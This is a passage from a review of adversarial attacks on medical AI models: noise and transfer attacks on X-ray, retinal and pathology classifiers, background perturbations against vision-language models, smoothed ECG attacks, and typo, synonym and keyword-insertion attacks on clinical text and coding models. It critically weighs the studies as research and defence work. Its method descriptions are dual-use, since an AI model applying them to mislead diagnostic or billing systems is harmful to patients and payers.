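Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they said often need a change of more than 8/255. They took that figure from an earlier paper on targeted attacks, which must make the model assign a photograph to one chosen category. Their own attacks succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer. The two kinds of attack are not comparable on photographs from a collection with a thousand categories, because almost any of those categories would count as a wrong answer. Their own results also suggest that attacks get easier as the number of categories grows. With a one-step attack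 at 0.3/255, accuracy on chest X-rays was 16.3% when the model chose between two diagnoses, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four, although accuracy on unaltered images also fell with more diagnoses. GoogLeNet, the photograph classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in 2014, misclassified an image after a change of 0.007, which is less than 2/255. The difference between medical and natural images is probably smaller than eightfold. Measuring it would require running the same attack, with the same goal, on similar networks trained on each kind of image.

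Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is the texture of medical images. They mapped which parts of an image most affected the loss, and these sensitive regions were unusually large in some medical images. They acknowledge that texture is only part of the explanation, since natural images can have complicated textures too.

The second explanation, which they consider more important, is that the networks are larger than the task requires. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into many categories, while a two-way medical decision seems to need only simple patterns. When they moved images in adversarial directions, the loss rose very steeply for the medical images they examined and stayed nearly flat for natural images. They attribute the steepness to the networks' excess capacity. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the loss around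 individual images. A more direct test would compare large and small networks trained on the same X-rays.

Later work suggests that a smaller network would not solve the problem by itself. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several compact models on small medical datasets, and all of them performed sharply worse under both the one-step attack and PGD. But white-box attacks do not always make a model fail completely. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), an optimisation-based white-box attack succeeded about half the time against a model that detects faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient.

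### What the attacker's model shares with the target

The success of an attack built on a surrogate model depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) pointed out that all the earlier black-box studies they knew of in medical imaging had trained both models on the same data. In the 2018 experiments, the two models also had the same architecture and the same ImageNet pre-training. An outsider attacking a commercial product might have none of these advantages.

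Bortsova and colleagues therefore varied them one at a time. They used public collections of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph node tissue, and split each training collection into halves with no patients in common. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about two and a half grey levels. The table shows the target's AUC when both models had the same architecture, averaged over two architectures and over the one-step attack and PGD.

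| Condition | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both models pre-trained, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Target without pre-training, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pre-trained, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pre-trained, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Neither pre-trained, different patients, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

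On eye images, the attack lowered the AUC by 0.94 when both models had been pre-trained on ImageNet and by 0.42 when neither had. On chest X-rays, it lowered the AUC by 0.47 with pre-training and 0.27 without. Pre-training had the opposite effect on lymph node images, where the AUC fell by 0.26 with it and 0.46 without. It also hadn't improved accuracy on those images, though it had improved accuracy greatly on eye images. The researchers suggest that a network keeps more of the features it learned from photographs when they are useful for the medical task. Two networks that have kept the same features then tend to make the same mistakes.

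Training the surrogate on different patients from the target model weakened the attack, raising the target's AUC under attack by 0.12 on retinal images, 0.08 on chest images and 0.26 on lymph node images. When the surrogate also had a different architecture and half as much training data, the attack lowered the retinal model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.80.

Experiments by Bortsova and colleagues suggest that keeping training data private gives weak protection to a model pre-trained on the same public data as the attacker's. They trained retinal models on about 3,900 images and attacked them with surrogates trained on 39,000 images of other patients. When both models were pre-trained and had the same architecture, the target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. With different architectures, it still fell to 0.45. Without pre-training, the attack had almost no effect, but the target's AUC was only 0.61 before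 the attack, which is too low for clinical use.

As a control, the group also shuffled the computed changes among the pixels, which kept their sizes but destroyed the pattern. On eye images, the shuffled noise lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.85, while the unshuffled noise lowered it to 0.44 with the one-step attack and 0.56 with PGD. In this case the cruder one-step attack transferred better, so the ranking of attacks in white-box tests does not reliably predict their ranking in black-box tests.

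Bortsova and colleagues also disagree with the claim that medical systems are easy to attack. In their black-box tests, the noise became visible before the attacks reached full strength. On X-rays, it was already faintly visible at the budget in the table. They judged visibility by eye and with an image-similarity formula, and recommended a blinded test with medical experts.

Architecture also affects robustness to attack with other kinds of medical image. In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026), ResNeXt models resisted attacks computed on other networks better than the other models did, and attacks computed on ResNeXt models transferred less well to other networks.

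### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), later published in *Nature Medicine*, Han, Hu and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples also occur outside images. They trained a 13-layer network, whose design had won a public competition in 2017, to sort recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The network classified 88% of the test recordings correctly.

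Ordinary PGD worked poorly as a disguise because it left small square steps in the tracing, and a heart doesn't produce those. The researchers therefore added a smoothing stage:

x′ = x + (1/m) Σᵢ (θ ∗ Kᵢ).

The attacker chooses θ, a list of raw changes in voltage. Each Kᵢ is a bell-shaped set of weights, and the operation ∗ replaces every point of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack averages the results from bells of several widths and adds them to the original tracing. PGD then runs on θ instead of the tracing, so every candidate change is smooth.

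The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly. Two heart and medicine specialists looked at 250 pairs of original and altered tracings. On average, they judged that both tracings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs, so the changes seem to have preserved the label. When asked to pick the altered tracing in a pair, they were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% of the time for the smooth version, compared with 50% for guessing.

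Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, also attacked ECG classifiers successfully, under two different threat models, so the weakness extends beyond images. But an ECG resembles an image in that an attacker can change each of thousands of measurements by a small fraction. Diagnosis codes can't change by a fraction, so these studies provide little evidence about them. Han and colleagues' smoothing stage is more relevant to notes and codes, since it shows that an attack can obey a rule about what looks medically plausible and still succeed in most cases.

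### What radiologists notice

The best-known test of whether doctors notice altered images used a different kind of alteration. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks to edit mammograms. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks, in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The networks inserted tissue that looked cancerous into healthy mammograms and removed it from mammograms of women with cancer.

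The group tested the edited images on a breast cancer model it had built. The model had classified 363 of the images correctly before editing, and it gave the opposite answer for 251 of them (69.1%) afterward. Removing a cancer changed the model's answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one changed it in 209 of 319.

This 69.1% does not belong with the results for PGD, because the edits changed the anatomy in the picture. A model that answers "no cancer" after the tumour has been removed has read the picture correctly, even though the patient has cancer. In this reference's terms, the edited mammogram is a forgery. The study's results support this reading. When the researchers scored the model against what the edited images were supposed to show, its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images, so it apparently read the forgeries better than the real mammograms.

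Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them edited, and had to say whether each was real. They were not asked for a diagnosis.

| Reader | Years of experience | Edited images recognised | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 94% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 100% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 94% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% | 61% |

The readers' experience did not predict how well they did. They then studied 100 pairs of real and edited images, with the differences shown alongside, and retook the test on new images. Reader 3 improved from 35% to 51% on the edited images, with little loss of accuracy on the real ones. Reader 2 rose from 51% to 65% on the edited images but now recognised only 49% of the real ones, and Reader 5 fell from 44% to 27% on the edited images.

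In a clinic these radiologists would not be looking for fakes, so they would probably catch fewer. But they would have the patient's earlier mammograms and notes, and a tumour that had vanished since the last visit would be suspicious. The experiment used images at reduced resolution, and we can't tell from it which effect is larger.

Zhou and colleagues point out that noise too faint to see does not hide a tumour from a radiologist who reads the same image as the model, so the model's wrong answer will look odd. This kind of attack is therefore most dangerous where no one looks at the image, or where the doctor trusts the model more than the image.

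### Attacks on foundation models and vision-language models

Since 2025, researchers have turned to larger models that many hospitals and companies could share. A pathology foundation model is a network trained on a very large collection of tissue images. It turns each new image into a list of numbers, called features, and a hospital can train its own small classifier on these features.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a single noise pattern that spoils these features for almost any image. They used a variant of PGD that minimises the similarity between the features of the original and altered images, in place of using the loss. During the computation, they also hid random parts of the image and dropped random connections inside the network. Without this, the pattern did more damage to the model used to compute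 it and less to the others. The pattern could change each pixel value by up to 20 grey levels out of 256, four times the limit in the 2018 experiments. The computation used 900 images and took about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

The models had to sort images of small pieces of bowel tissue into nine classes. The researchers computed the pattern using a model called UNI2-h and reduced that model's accuracy to 12.3%, about the level of random guessing. When they applied the same pattern to models they had not used to compute it, Prov-GigaPath's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 48.7% and Virchow2's from 97.2% to 25.5%. Random noise of the same size hardly affected any of the seven models tested.

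The attackers never used the small classifiers on top, so a hospital would gain little by keeping its own classifier secret. This extends Bortsova and colleagues' result about shared pre-training to a layer of shared software. In line with their finding about different data, the pattern reduced accuracy by only about 20% on tissue images from another collection. Wang and colleagues tested small pieces of tissue, while a pathologist's diagnosis depends on whole slides made up of many such pieces. They expect slide-level models to be vulnerable as well, but did not test them.

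Vision-language models take an image together with a question and answer in words. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked six of them, including two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method first outlines the medically important part of the image and leaves it alone. It then changes up to ten squares of background, by at most 16 grey levels, using four public image models as surrogates. The changes make the background resemble, to those surrogates, a picture of a false diagnosis written out as text. They also draw the model's attention away from the lesion. In one example the model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal. (Instructions hidden in an image for a language model to follow are a separate kind of attack.)

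Confining the changes to the background is a sensible way to preserve the label, but the results are harder to interpret. For its main comparison, the group had another language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well each answer had been changed into a plausible wrong diagnosis. The score was 0.79 for InternVL, an open model, and between 0.46 and 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores rate quality, so 0.79 does not mean that 79% of the diagnoses were wrong. A smaller test on 100 chest X-rays did count wrong answers, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLlama-Vision, a specialised medical model. The evidence that an attacker can influence commercial models without access to them is fairly good, but the study does not establish how many patients' images such a model would misread.

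In a May 2026 audit, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf tested a model that classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. They trained the model on 600 images from a collection of 85,318 and tested it on 150. A one-step white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 0.021 reduced its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.2% to 69.8%).

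The audit's attack took only one step, so it doesn't measure the worst case. Its result can't be typical of one-step attacks either, because Ma and colleagues' one-step attack on chest X-rays reduced accuracy to 1.9% with a much smaller perturbation budget. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ.

Gabriel and Yusuf also argue that clinical models may already be in danger without any attacker, because scanner differences and image compression change images about as much as an attack does. This does not follow, because shuffled noise of the same size as an attack did almost no harm in Bortsova and colleagues' tests. Differences between scanners can reduce a model's accuracy, but an experiment with adversarial noise does not show by how much.

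### From research models to devices in use

Most of these groups trained a research model on a public dataset and altered its input data directly, and none attacked a medical device in clinical use. Bortsova and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker's image goes directly into the network. In a hospital, software may first crop, resize or compress the image, though some attacks might survive this. Han and colleagues added random noise to their altered ECGs and smoothed them again, and could still produce working adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. But that noise was simulated, and a change of a third of a grey level would be unlikely to survive being saved as an ordinary image file. An attacker would also need access to the data from a recording device. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible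 to adversarial attack* (2020), the ECG researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find it difficult to repeat their attack on data from a real device.

Experiments on public datasets also don't capture what an attacker doesn't know about the target model. Under Bortsova and colleagues' attacks, the pre-trained retinal model's AUC ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, depending only on what the surrogate model shared with it. An outsider can't tell where in that range a commercial device would fall. Its maker may have used private images and an unusual network, which would make the laboratory figures too pessimistic, or may have started from the same public network as everyone else.

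These experiments count a model's wrong answers, not harm to patients. Zhou and colleagues did involve radiologists, but asked them to spot fakes and left the effect on their diagnoses to future work. It is unknown how often a doctor would follow a model's wrong answer, or how often anyone would attempt an attack. The frequency of attacks depends on motives and opportunities that a dataset doesn't contain.

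A manufacturer could answer some of these questions about its own product. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the company, or an outside organisation working with it, could privately test a closed system under the most likely attack conditions. The testers could include the device's real image processing and would not have to guess which network it uses.

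## Experiments on classifiers that read clinical text

PGD's small steps are impossible in text, so attacks on models that read clinical notes have used edits a person could make at a keyboard.

### Characters, words and sentences

*Implications of Minimum Description Length for Adversarial Attack in Natural Language Processing* sorts text attacks by the size of the unit they change. A character-level attack inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters, as in "hypertnesion". A word-level attack replaces whole words, usually with near-synonyms, such as "illness" for "disease". A sentence-level attack adds or alters longer stretches of text. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, describe an early example in which researchers added a sentence to the end of a passage. The sentence distracted question-answering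 software but did not change the correct answer. Medical experiments have concentrated on character-level and word-level attacks.

Most of these attacks run the same loop:

1. The attacker ranks the words by their influence on the model's answer. A white-box attacker can use gradients. A black-box attacker can delete each word in turn and run the model again.
2. For the most influential word, the attacker lists possible replacements, such as typos or synonyms.
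3. The attacker discards replacements that fail some test of similarity, for example because a noun has become a verb.
4. The attacker runs the model on each remaining version and keeps the most damaging one.
5. The attacker moves to another word, and stops when the answer changes or the budget runs out.

In the black-box version, the influence of word i is

Iᵢ = P(y | whole text) − P(y | text without word i),

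where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 80%. If deleting "infiltrate" lowers this to 55% and deleting "patient" lowers it to 79%, the attacker starts with "infiltrate". The loop is a greedy search, like those used on diagnosis codes.

### Typos against a coding model

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) used typos to attack a model that assigns ICD-9 codes. They believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples in clinical text. The discharge summaries came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, where human coders had assigned ICD-9 codes to each stay. Raja and Tuwani kept only the 50 most common codes because they thought rare codes were too easy to attack. An attacker could find the few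 keywords associated with a rare code and add them to a summary or remove them.

They attacked a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text. Each filter responds to certain short runs of words, and this network keeps only the filter's strongest response anywhere in the document. They trained it on 8,067 summaries and attacked it on 1,725 others, with an average length of about 1,400 words.

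The researchers measured the damage by top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-ranked codes that the human coders had also assigned. In each round, the program found the word with the largest gradient and generated every possible typo of four kinds: an inserted letter, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, or a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. It ran the model on each version, kept the typo that lowered precision most, and moved on to a different word. For comparison, they ran the program on words picked at random.

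| Top-5 precision, by choice of words | No typos | 10 typos | 20 typos | 30 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

Before the attack, about 3.1 of the top five codes were right. Thirty typos, roughly 2% of the words, reduced this to 1.9, while thirty in randomly chosen words reduced it to 2.8. Ordinary careless typing would probably do even less harm, because the program still picked the worst typo for each randomly chosen word.

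The attack works because the software replaces every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries with the same marker, "UNK", for unknown. A doctor who reads "tacheostomy" recognises a tracheostomy, but the model probably receives only the marker. For this model, thirty typos are therefore much like thirty deletions, and which word the attacker misspells matters far more than how. A typo that happens to produce another real word is an exception, as when the program changed "tube feeds" to "ttube fees".

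One of the altered summaries described a heart bypass patient. Before the changes, the model's top five codes were all correct, including those for the bypass, high blood pressure and high blood lipids. After twenty typos, such as "hypertnesion" and "hyperlipiddemia", only one of the five was correct, and the new codes included a blood transfusion and atrial fibrillation. A hospital billing from that list would have left out an expensive operation, so a fraudulent biller would have no use for such an attack. Raja and Tuwani tried only to lower precision, not to add a chosen, better-paid code.

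On a few summaries the typos raised the model's precision, from 0.2 to 0.8 on one with ten typos and from 0.4 to 1.0 on another with twenty. This probably happened because the program had to make an edit in every round, even when every available typo improved the model's answer. The researchers say that modifying the algorithm would prevent this and lower the average further, so 0.377 is not the worst case.

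The experiment also gave the attacker a large advantage, since a doctor who writes notes for a commercial coding product would not normally have access to its gradients. It covered only one model, whose design dated from 2014. The researchers did not attack the other network they had trained, which had lower precision and took longer to run.

### Attacks on biomedical language models

Many newer text classifiers are versions of BERT, a 2018 language model trained first on a large body of text and then for a particular task. BERT splits an unknown word into fragments that are in its vocabulary, so "tacheostomy" is no longer replaced by a marker. Raja and Tuwani predicted that typos would still cause problems, because a misspelt word splits into different fragments from the correct spelling.

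Experiments on BERT support them. In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) tested models that find chemical and disease names in abstracts of medical papers. The table shows results for a version of BERT trained on both abstracts and hospital notes. The F1 score combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of the true names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

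| Change to the medical terms | F1, chemicals | F1, diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.894 | 0.828 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 0.728 | 0.467 |
| One letter replaced by a keyboard neighbour | 0.578 | 0.360 |
| Term replaced by a synonym | 0.741 | 0.345 |

These edits followed fixed rules, without a search for the most damaging ones. However, the researchers altered every medical term their software picked out, which allowed a large number of edits. Their synonyms were also loose, because the software looked for the "most similar or related" term in a medical vocabulary, and a related term can name a different disease.

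Araujo and colleagues also tested models that rate how similar two medical sentences are. Typos lowered the correlation between model scores and human ratings from 0.832 to 0.656 or 0.622, depending on the kind of typo. Synonyms raised it slightly, to 0.844. The researchers had altered only one sentence in each pair, and they suspect that the new term sometimes matched the wording of the other sentence.

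Moradi and Samwald used stronger attacks, in which programs searched for damaging edits. Across four language models and five tasks, character-level attacks lowered scores by an average of 21.0 points out of 100, and word-level attacks lowered them by 18.9 points.

| Task | Score before attack, range over four models | Average drop, characters | Average drop, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between a disease and a treatment | 89.0–92.4 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
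| Whether one medical sentence follows from another | 84.9–87.7 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Similarity of two clinical sentences | 86.0–88.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Role of a sentence in an abstract, such as "method" | 91.3–92.8 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| Answering research questions | 81.7–83.5 | 20.1 | 17.9 |

Of these tasks, only the two that compare pairs of sentences use clinical text. On both, the model trained on hospital notes scored highest under attack. But in Araujo and colleagues' tests on abstracts, adding hospital notes to the training text more often made the model weaker against attack. A model may resist attack best when it is trained on the same kind of text it has to classify.

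Hiding the model's parameters protected it very little. Moradi and Samwald ran one attack method, TextBugger, both with gradients (white-box) and without them (black-box). Averaged over all the models and tasks, its typos lowered performance by 20.3 points with gradients and 21.8 without, and its word replacements lowered it by 19.8 and 18.3. Moradi and Samwald conclude that white-box attacks generally do more damage, but in this direct comparison the difference was small, and the typos did more damage without gradients. The black-box attacker still needed to query the model many times and see its confidence scores.

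*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) presents a black-box attack designed for medical text. It targets classifiers that decide whether a sentence reports a harmful effect of a drug. The attack first tries synonyms from drug and disease databases and ordinary words suggested by a language model. If these fail, it tries typos, and finally it writes numbers out as words. On a collection of medical sentences, it reduced the accuracy of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical papers, from 87% to 45% by changing 7% of the words. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a general-purpose variant of BERT, fell only from 86% to 70%, even though the attack changed 23% of the words.

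### When a synonym changes the diagnosis

Mondal also asked two domain experts to label 100 altered texts from each attack. On the medical sentences, they chose the original label for 90% of the texts altered by BBAEG, but for only 78% of those altered by TextFooler, a general-purpose attack that replaces words with others close in meaning. Experts disagree about some unaltered sentences too, so these figures don't show exactly how often an attack changed the right answer. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that poorly chosen synonyms account for much of the disagreement with the original labels on TextFooler's texts, so some of the classifier errors counted as TextFooler's successes are probably correct answers to a text whose meaning had changed.

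Moradi and Samwald also used TextFooler, among other methods, and one of their published examples has this problem. BioBERT's task was to classify whether a diagnosis followed from a patient's test results. The attack changed the diagnosis from an "acute STEMI", a type of heart attack, to a "severe STEMI", and BioBERT no longer classified it as following from the results. The researchers counted this as a failure of the model. But "acute" describes how suddenly an illness begins, and "severe" describes how bad it is. The test results indicate a heart attack but don't establish its severity, so BioBERT's new answer is defensible.

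Such mistakes are likely because of how these programs find synonyms. They represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and treat words with similar numbers as similar in meaning. "Acute" and "chronic" appear in much the same sentences, as do "left" and "right". These are some of the most important words in a note for a coding model. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) instructs a coding assistant to check details that include acute or chronic, left or right, severity, subtype, complications, and first or later visit. Changing any of these may change the correct ICD-10 code.

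Whether replacing a medical term changes the correct label depends on the task. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sorts medical papers by type of study. They could replace "colorectal cancer" with an advanced bladder cancer because a case-control study of either disease is still a case-control study. In their harshest test, they replaced every medical term they had identified with a different concept and added random word edits. The model then lost 25.4% of the labels it had previously got right. Replacing terms with synonyms did less damage. In a patient's note, changing colorectal cancer to bladder cancer would make the diagnosis false, and a coding model that output the code for bladder cancer would be coding the altered text correctly.

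*GAPS* (2025), a test of medical question answering, has a stricter rule that a reworded question must keep its medical entities, values, units and qualifiers. Yet one of the test's mild rewordings replaces a reduced eGFR (a measure of kidney function) with "kidneys not great". A doctor would understand the phrase well enough to answer a question, but a coder could not use it to assign a stage of kidney disease.

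Abbreviations cause a similar problem. GAPS includes replacing "non–ST-elevation MI" with "NSTEMI", which is safe because the abbreviation has one accepted meaning. But "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, so an attacker who shortens either term removes information that a human coder would need.

Negation needs the most care. The coding model *ShifaMind* (2026) uses one list of phrases that signal an absent condition, such as "denies", "free of" and "was ruled out", and another of phrases that only look like negations, such as "no increase". Deleting "denies" from "denies chest pain" makes the note false. Any doctor would still read the misspelling "dneies" as a denial, but a model might miss it and treat the chest pain as present. Typos are therefore better than synonyms at preserving the label, even though they look cruder. TextFooler does not change very common words, which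 usually protects "no" and "not" but would not protect "denies".

### Attacks that aim for a chosen code

Someone who wants to raise a payment needs a targeted attack. In a US hospital, the best target would be a secondary diagnosis classed as a "major complication or comorbidity". *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains that these diagnoses affect the payment more than ordinary complications do. The attacker would want a truthful note that makes the coding model add an unsupported major complication without changing the other codes. This is much harder than lowering the model's average precision, because nearly all wrong codes would be useless to the attacker.

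The closest experiment, reported in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification* (Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad, 2023), tested an attack on a convolutional network that sorts pathology reports into 25 categories of cancer. The attack added the name of one category to every report, using neither gradients nor queries to the model. The table shows the micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy when each report has one category.

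| Change to every report | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.962 |
| "Breast" once at the end | 0.800 |
| "Breast" three times at the end | 0.234 |
| "Breast" five times at the end | 0.149 |
| "Breast" three times at random places | 0.719 |
| "Sarcoma" three times at the end | 0.759 |
| Selected category names misspelt wherever they appear | 0.923 |
| All category names replaced by "breast" | 0.377 |

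The errors went in the intended direction. When the researchers inserted the word "breast" at random places, the number of reports classified as breast cancer rose from 134 of 1,272 to 359 with one copy and 878 with twenty. The added word works like an adversarial patch on an image. It is easy to see, and a pathologist who found "breast breast breast" at the end of a lung cancer report would still diagnose lung cancer. But replacing every category name with "breast" removes the true diagnosis from the text, so the result of 0.377 is little evidence of a weakness in the model.

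This shows that an attacker who knows almost nothing about a medical text classifier can push it towards a chosen category. But the model assigned each report only one of 25 categories. A medical coding model chooses several codes from tens of thousands, and the attacker has to add one without changing the others.

The central fear about billing is that a truthful note could earn a false code. As of December 2026, five searches of preprints, PubMed and the web had found no published attack that makes a coding model output a better-paid code. Searches for attacks on the notes given to current coding models also found none. These searches may have missed a paper, and a company that had tested its own product might not publish the result.

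The models have changed a great deal since Raja and Tuwani's experiment. Oracle has been deploying a language-model system that codes doctors' visits, according to *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025). Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, compared several modern designs on unaltered hospital summaries. PLM-ICD, a trained classifier, had an F1 score of 0.656 on common codes and 0.227 on rare ones. CodeSeeker, which leads a language model through fixed steps, reached 0.560 on rare codes with Claude Opus 4.6, but scored close to zero on a set of injury and accident codes. If Raja and Tuwani are right that rare codes depend on a few keywords, an attacker could plausibly exploit PLM-ICD's weakness on rare codes.

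Yock and colleagues also gave language models tools for searching the official code lists. The system rejected any code that had not come up in a search, which stopped the models from inventing codes. But the models had looked up and checked between 74% and 95% of the wrong codes they submitted. A lookup step is therefore not a reliable way to catch an attack that makes a real but wrong code seem plausible.

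An attack might only have to change a model's choice between two neighbouring codes. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) found that many errors on unaltered notes were near misses, such as choosing the code for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure when the patient had no heart failure. The best of the language models they tested with a simple prompt had an F1 score of 43.0 out of 100 for exact matches and 53.8 when a code in the same branch of the classification also counted. Nobody in this work tried to cause such errors with an attack.

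There is some direct evidence that recent coding models still depend on particular words. In a test of ShifaMind, researchers masked the names of relevant medical concepts in notes and, as a control, masked other words. In 631 of 917 cases (68.8%), masking the relevant names lowered the model's confidence in a correct diagnosis more than the control did. This makes it likely that an attacker could remove a code by altering the right words, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker could add one.

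Other recent papers test "robustness" without an attacker. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for accuracy on notes from a second hospital. *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders* (2026) reports that cutting the official code descriptions in half lowered a system's score on English ICD-10 coding from 27.4% to 15.8%, but someone who writes notes can't edit those descriptions. *Searching Clinical Data Using Generative AI* (2025) comes closer to testing an attack, because it used ChatGPT to reword queries to a code-search tool without changing their meaning. The best version of the tool was still right for 79.9% of the queries on one dataset and 88.2% on another, while other versions fell as low as 52% and 43.9%. ChatGPT did not choose its wording to defeat the tool, so a deliberate attacker could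 presumably do more damage.

The lack of targeted attacks may also reflect what dishonest billers find worthwhile. *The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026) argues that attackers would do better to exploit existing differences between coded data and clinical reality than to perturb a model's input. That is a reasonable guess about motives, but it doesn't show whether the models would withstand an attack.

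### Comparison with the imaging results

Adversarial examples clearly exist for models that read medical text, even if we discount the results that rely on doubtful synonyms. Typos, which leave the facts legible to a doctor, lowered the scores of both the older convolutional network and the BERT models.

The measured drops in performance are smaller than in imaging. White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' three image models to zero, whereas Raja and Tuwani's coding model kept about 60% of its original precision. But the image attacker could change every pixel, while the text attacker could change only about one word in fifty. The coding model's precision was also still falling when the experiment ended. It fell by 0.07 over the first ten typos and by nearly 0.09 over each of the next two sets of ten. Raja and Tuwani stopped at thirty because they ran short of computing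 power. The smaller drop may therefore be due more to the limit on changes to the text than to the model itself.

The attacks require little computation. A full run over the 1,725 summaries took 8 to 16 hours on an old graphics card, or roughly 17 to 33 seconds per summary. Access is also easier than in imaging, because the person who writes the note doesn't have to break into the computer system. However, the changes are harder to hide. Faint noise in an X-ray is invisible, while anyone can see a typo, and a spelling checker might correct it before the text reaches the model. Clinical notes already contain many genuine typos, though, so a few more might not arouse suspicion.

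Without computing anything from the model, an attacker can also do more harm with text than with images. Shuffled noise did almost no harm to Bortsova and colleagues' image models, so an image attacker needs gradients from the target or from a surrogate. When Araujo and colleagues put random typos in the medical terms, the score for finding diseases fell by almost half or more. Fatehi and colleagues needed only the name of a cancer for their attack. A doctor or an experienced coder already knows which words in a note indicate the diagnosis, and for some of these models that knowledge would replace much of the computation.

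## Experiments on models that read diagnosis codes

Typos were the edit least likely to change the meaning in the text experiments, because a doctor still reads "hypertnesion" as hypertension. Diagnosis codes have no equivalent, since changing a digit gives either the code for another condition or a string that the software rejects. An attacker has to add, remove or replace a code, and each of these alters the recorded facts.

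### Visits and codes

Models that predict disease from codes usually represent a patient's history as a list of visits, each containing an unordered set of codes. In one real record of six visits, the fifth contains two ICD-9 codes, 724.2 (lumbago) and 496 (chronic airway obstruction). A model with a vocabulary of 8,692 codes could receive that visit as a row of 8,690 zeros and two ones.

A patient's history is a sequence of visits, each containing an unordered set of codes. The gaps between visits vary from days to years, and some models use the dates. An attacker therefore has to choose both which code to change and where in the history to change it.

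### Vital signs and laboratory values

Some of the earliest work on patient records attacked measurements instead of codes. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained a recurrent neural network to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The input was 48 hours of readings for six vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 laboratory values, such as sodium. The researchers rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. The network's AUC was 0.91.

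Their white-box attack looks for an altered record X̃ that minimises

max{Z_old(X̃) − Z_new(X̃), 0} + λ · Σ|X̃ᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ|.

Z_old and Z_new are the network's raw scores for its original answer and for the answer the attacker wants. The first part falls to zero once the attacker's answer has the higher score. The second part adds up the sizes of all the changes and multiplies the total by λ. After each step, the program moves every altered value back towards the original by λ, so changes smaller than λ disappear. With λ at 0.01, a change of 0.004 in a sodium reading would disappear, and a change of 0.05 would shrink to 0.04.

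Sun and colleagues wanted their attack to change few values in a record, whereas PGD makes tiny changes to all the pixels of an image. One reason was that many simultaneous changes could give the patient illnesses he never had. Their example is an attack that adds both hypertension and heart failure to the record of someone with neither, though adding heart failure alone would be just as false. The other reason was that they wanted to use the attack to screen for the measurements where an error would do the most damage, and an attack that alters every measurement can't single these out.

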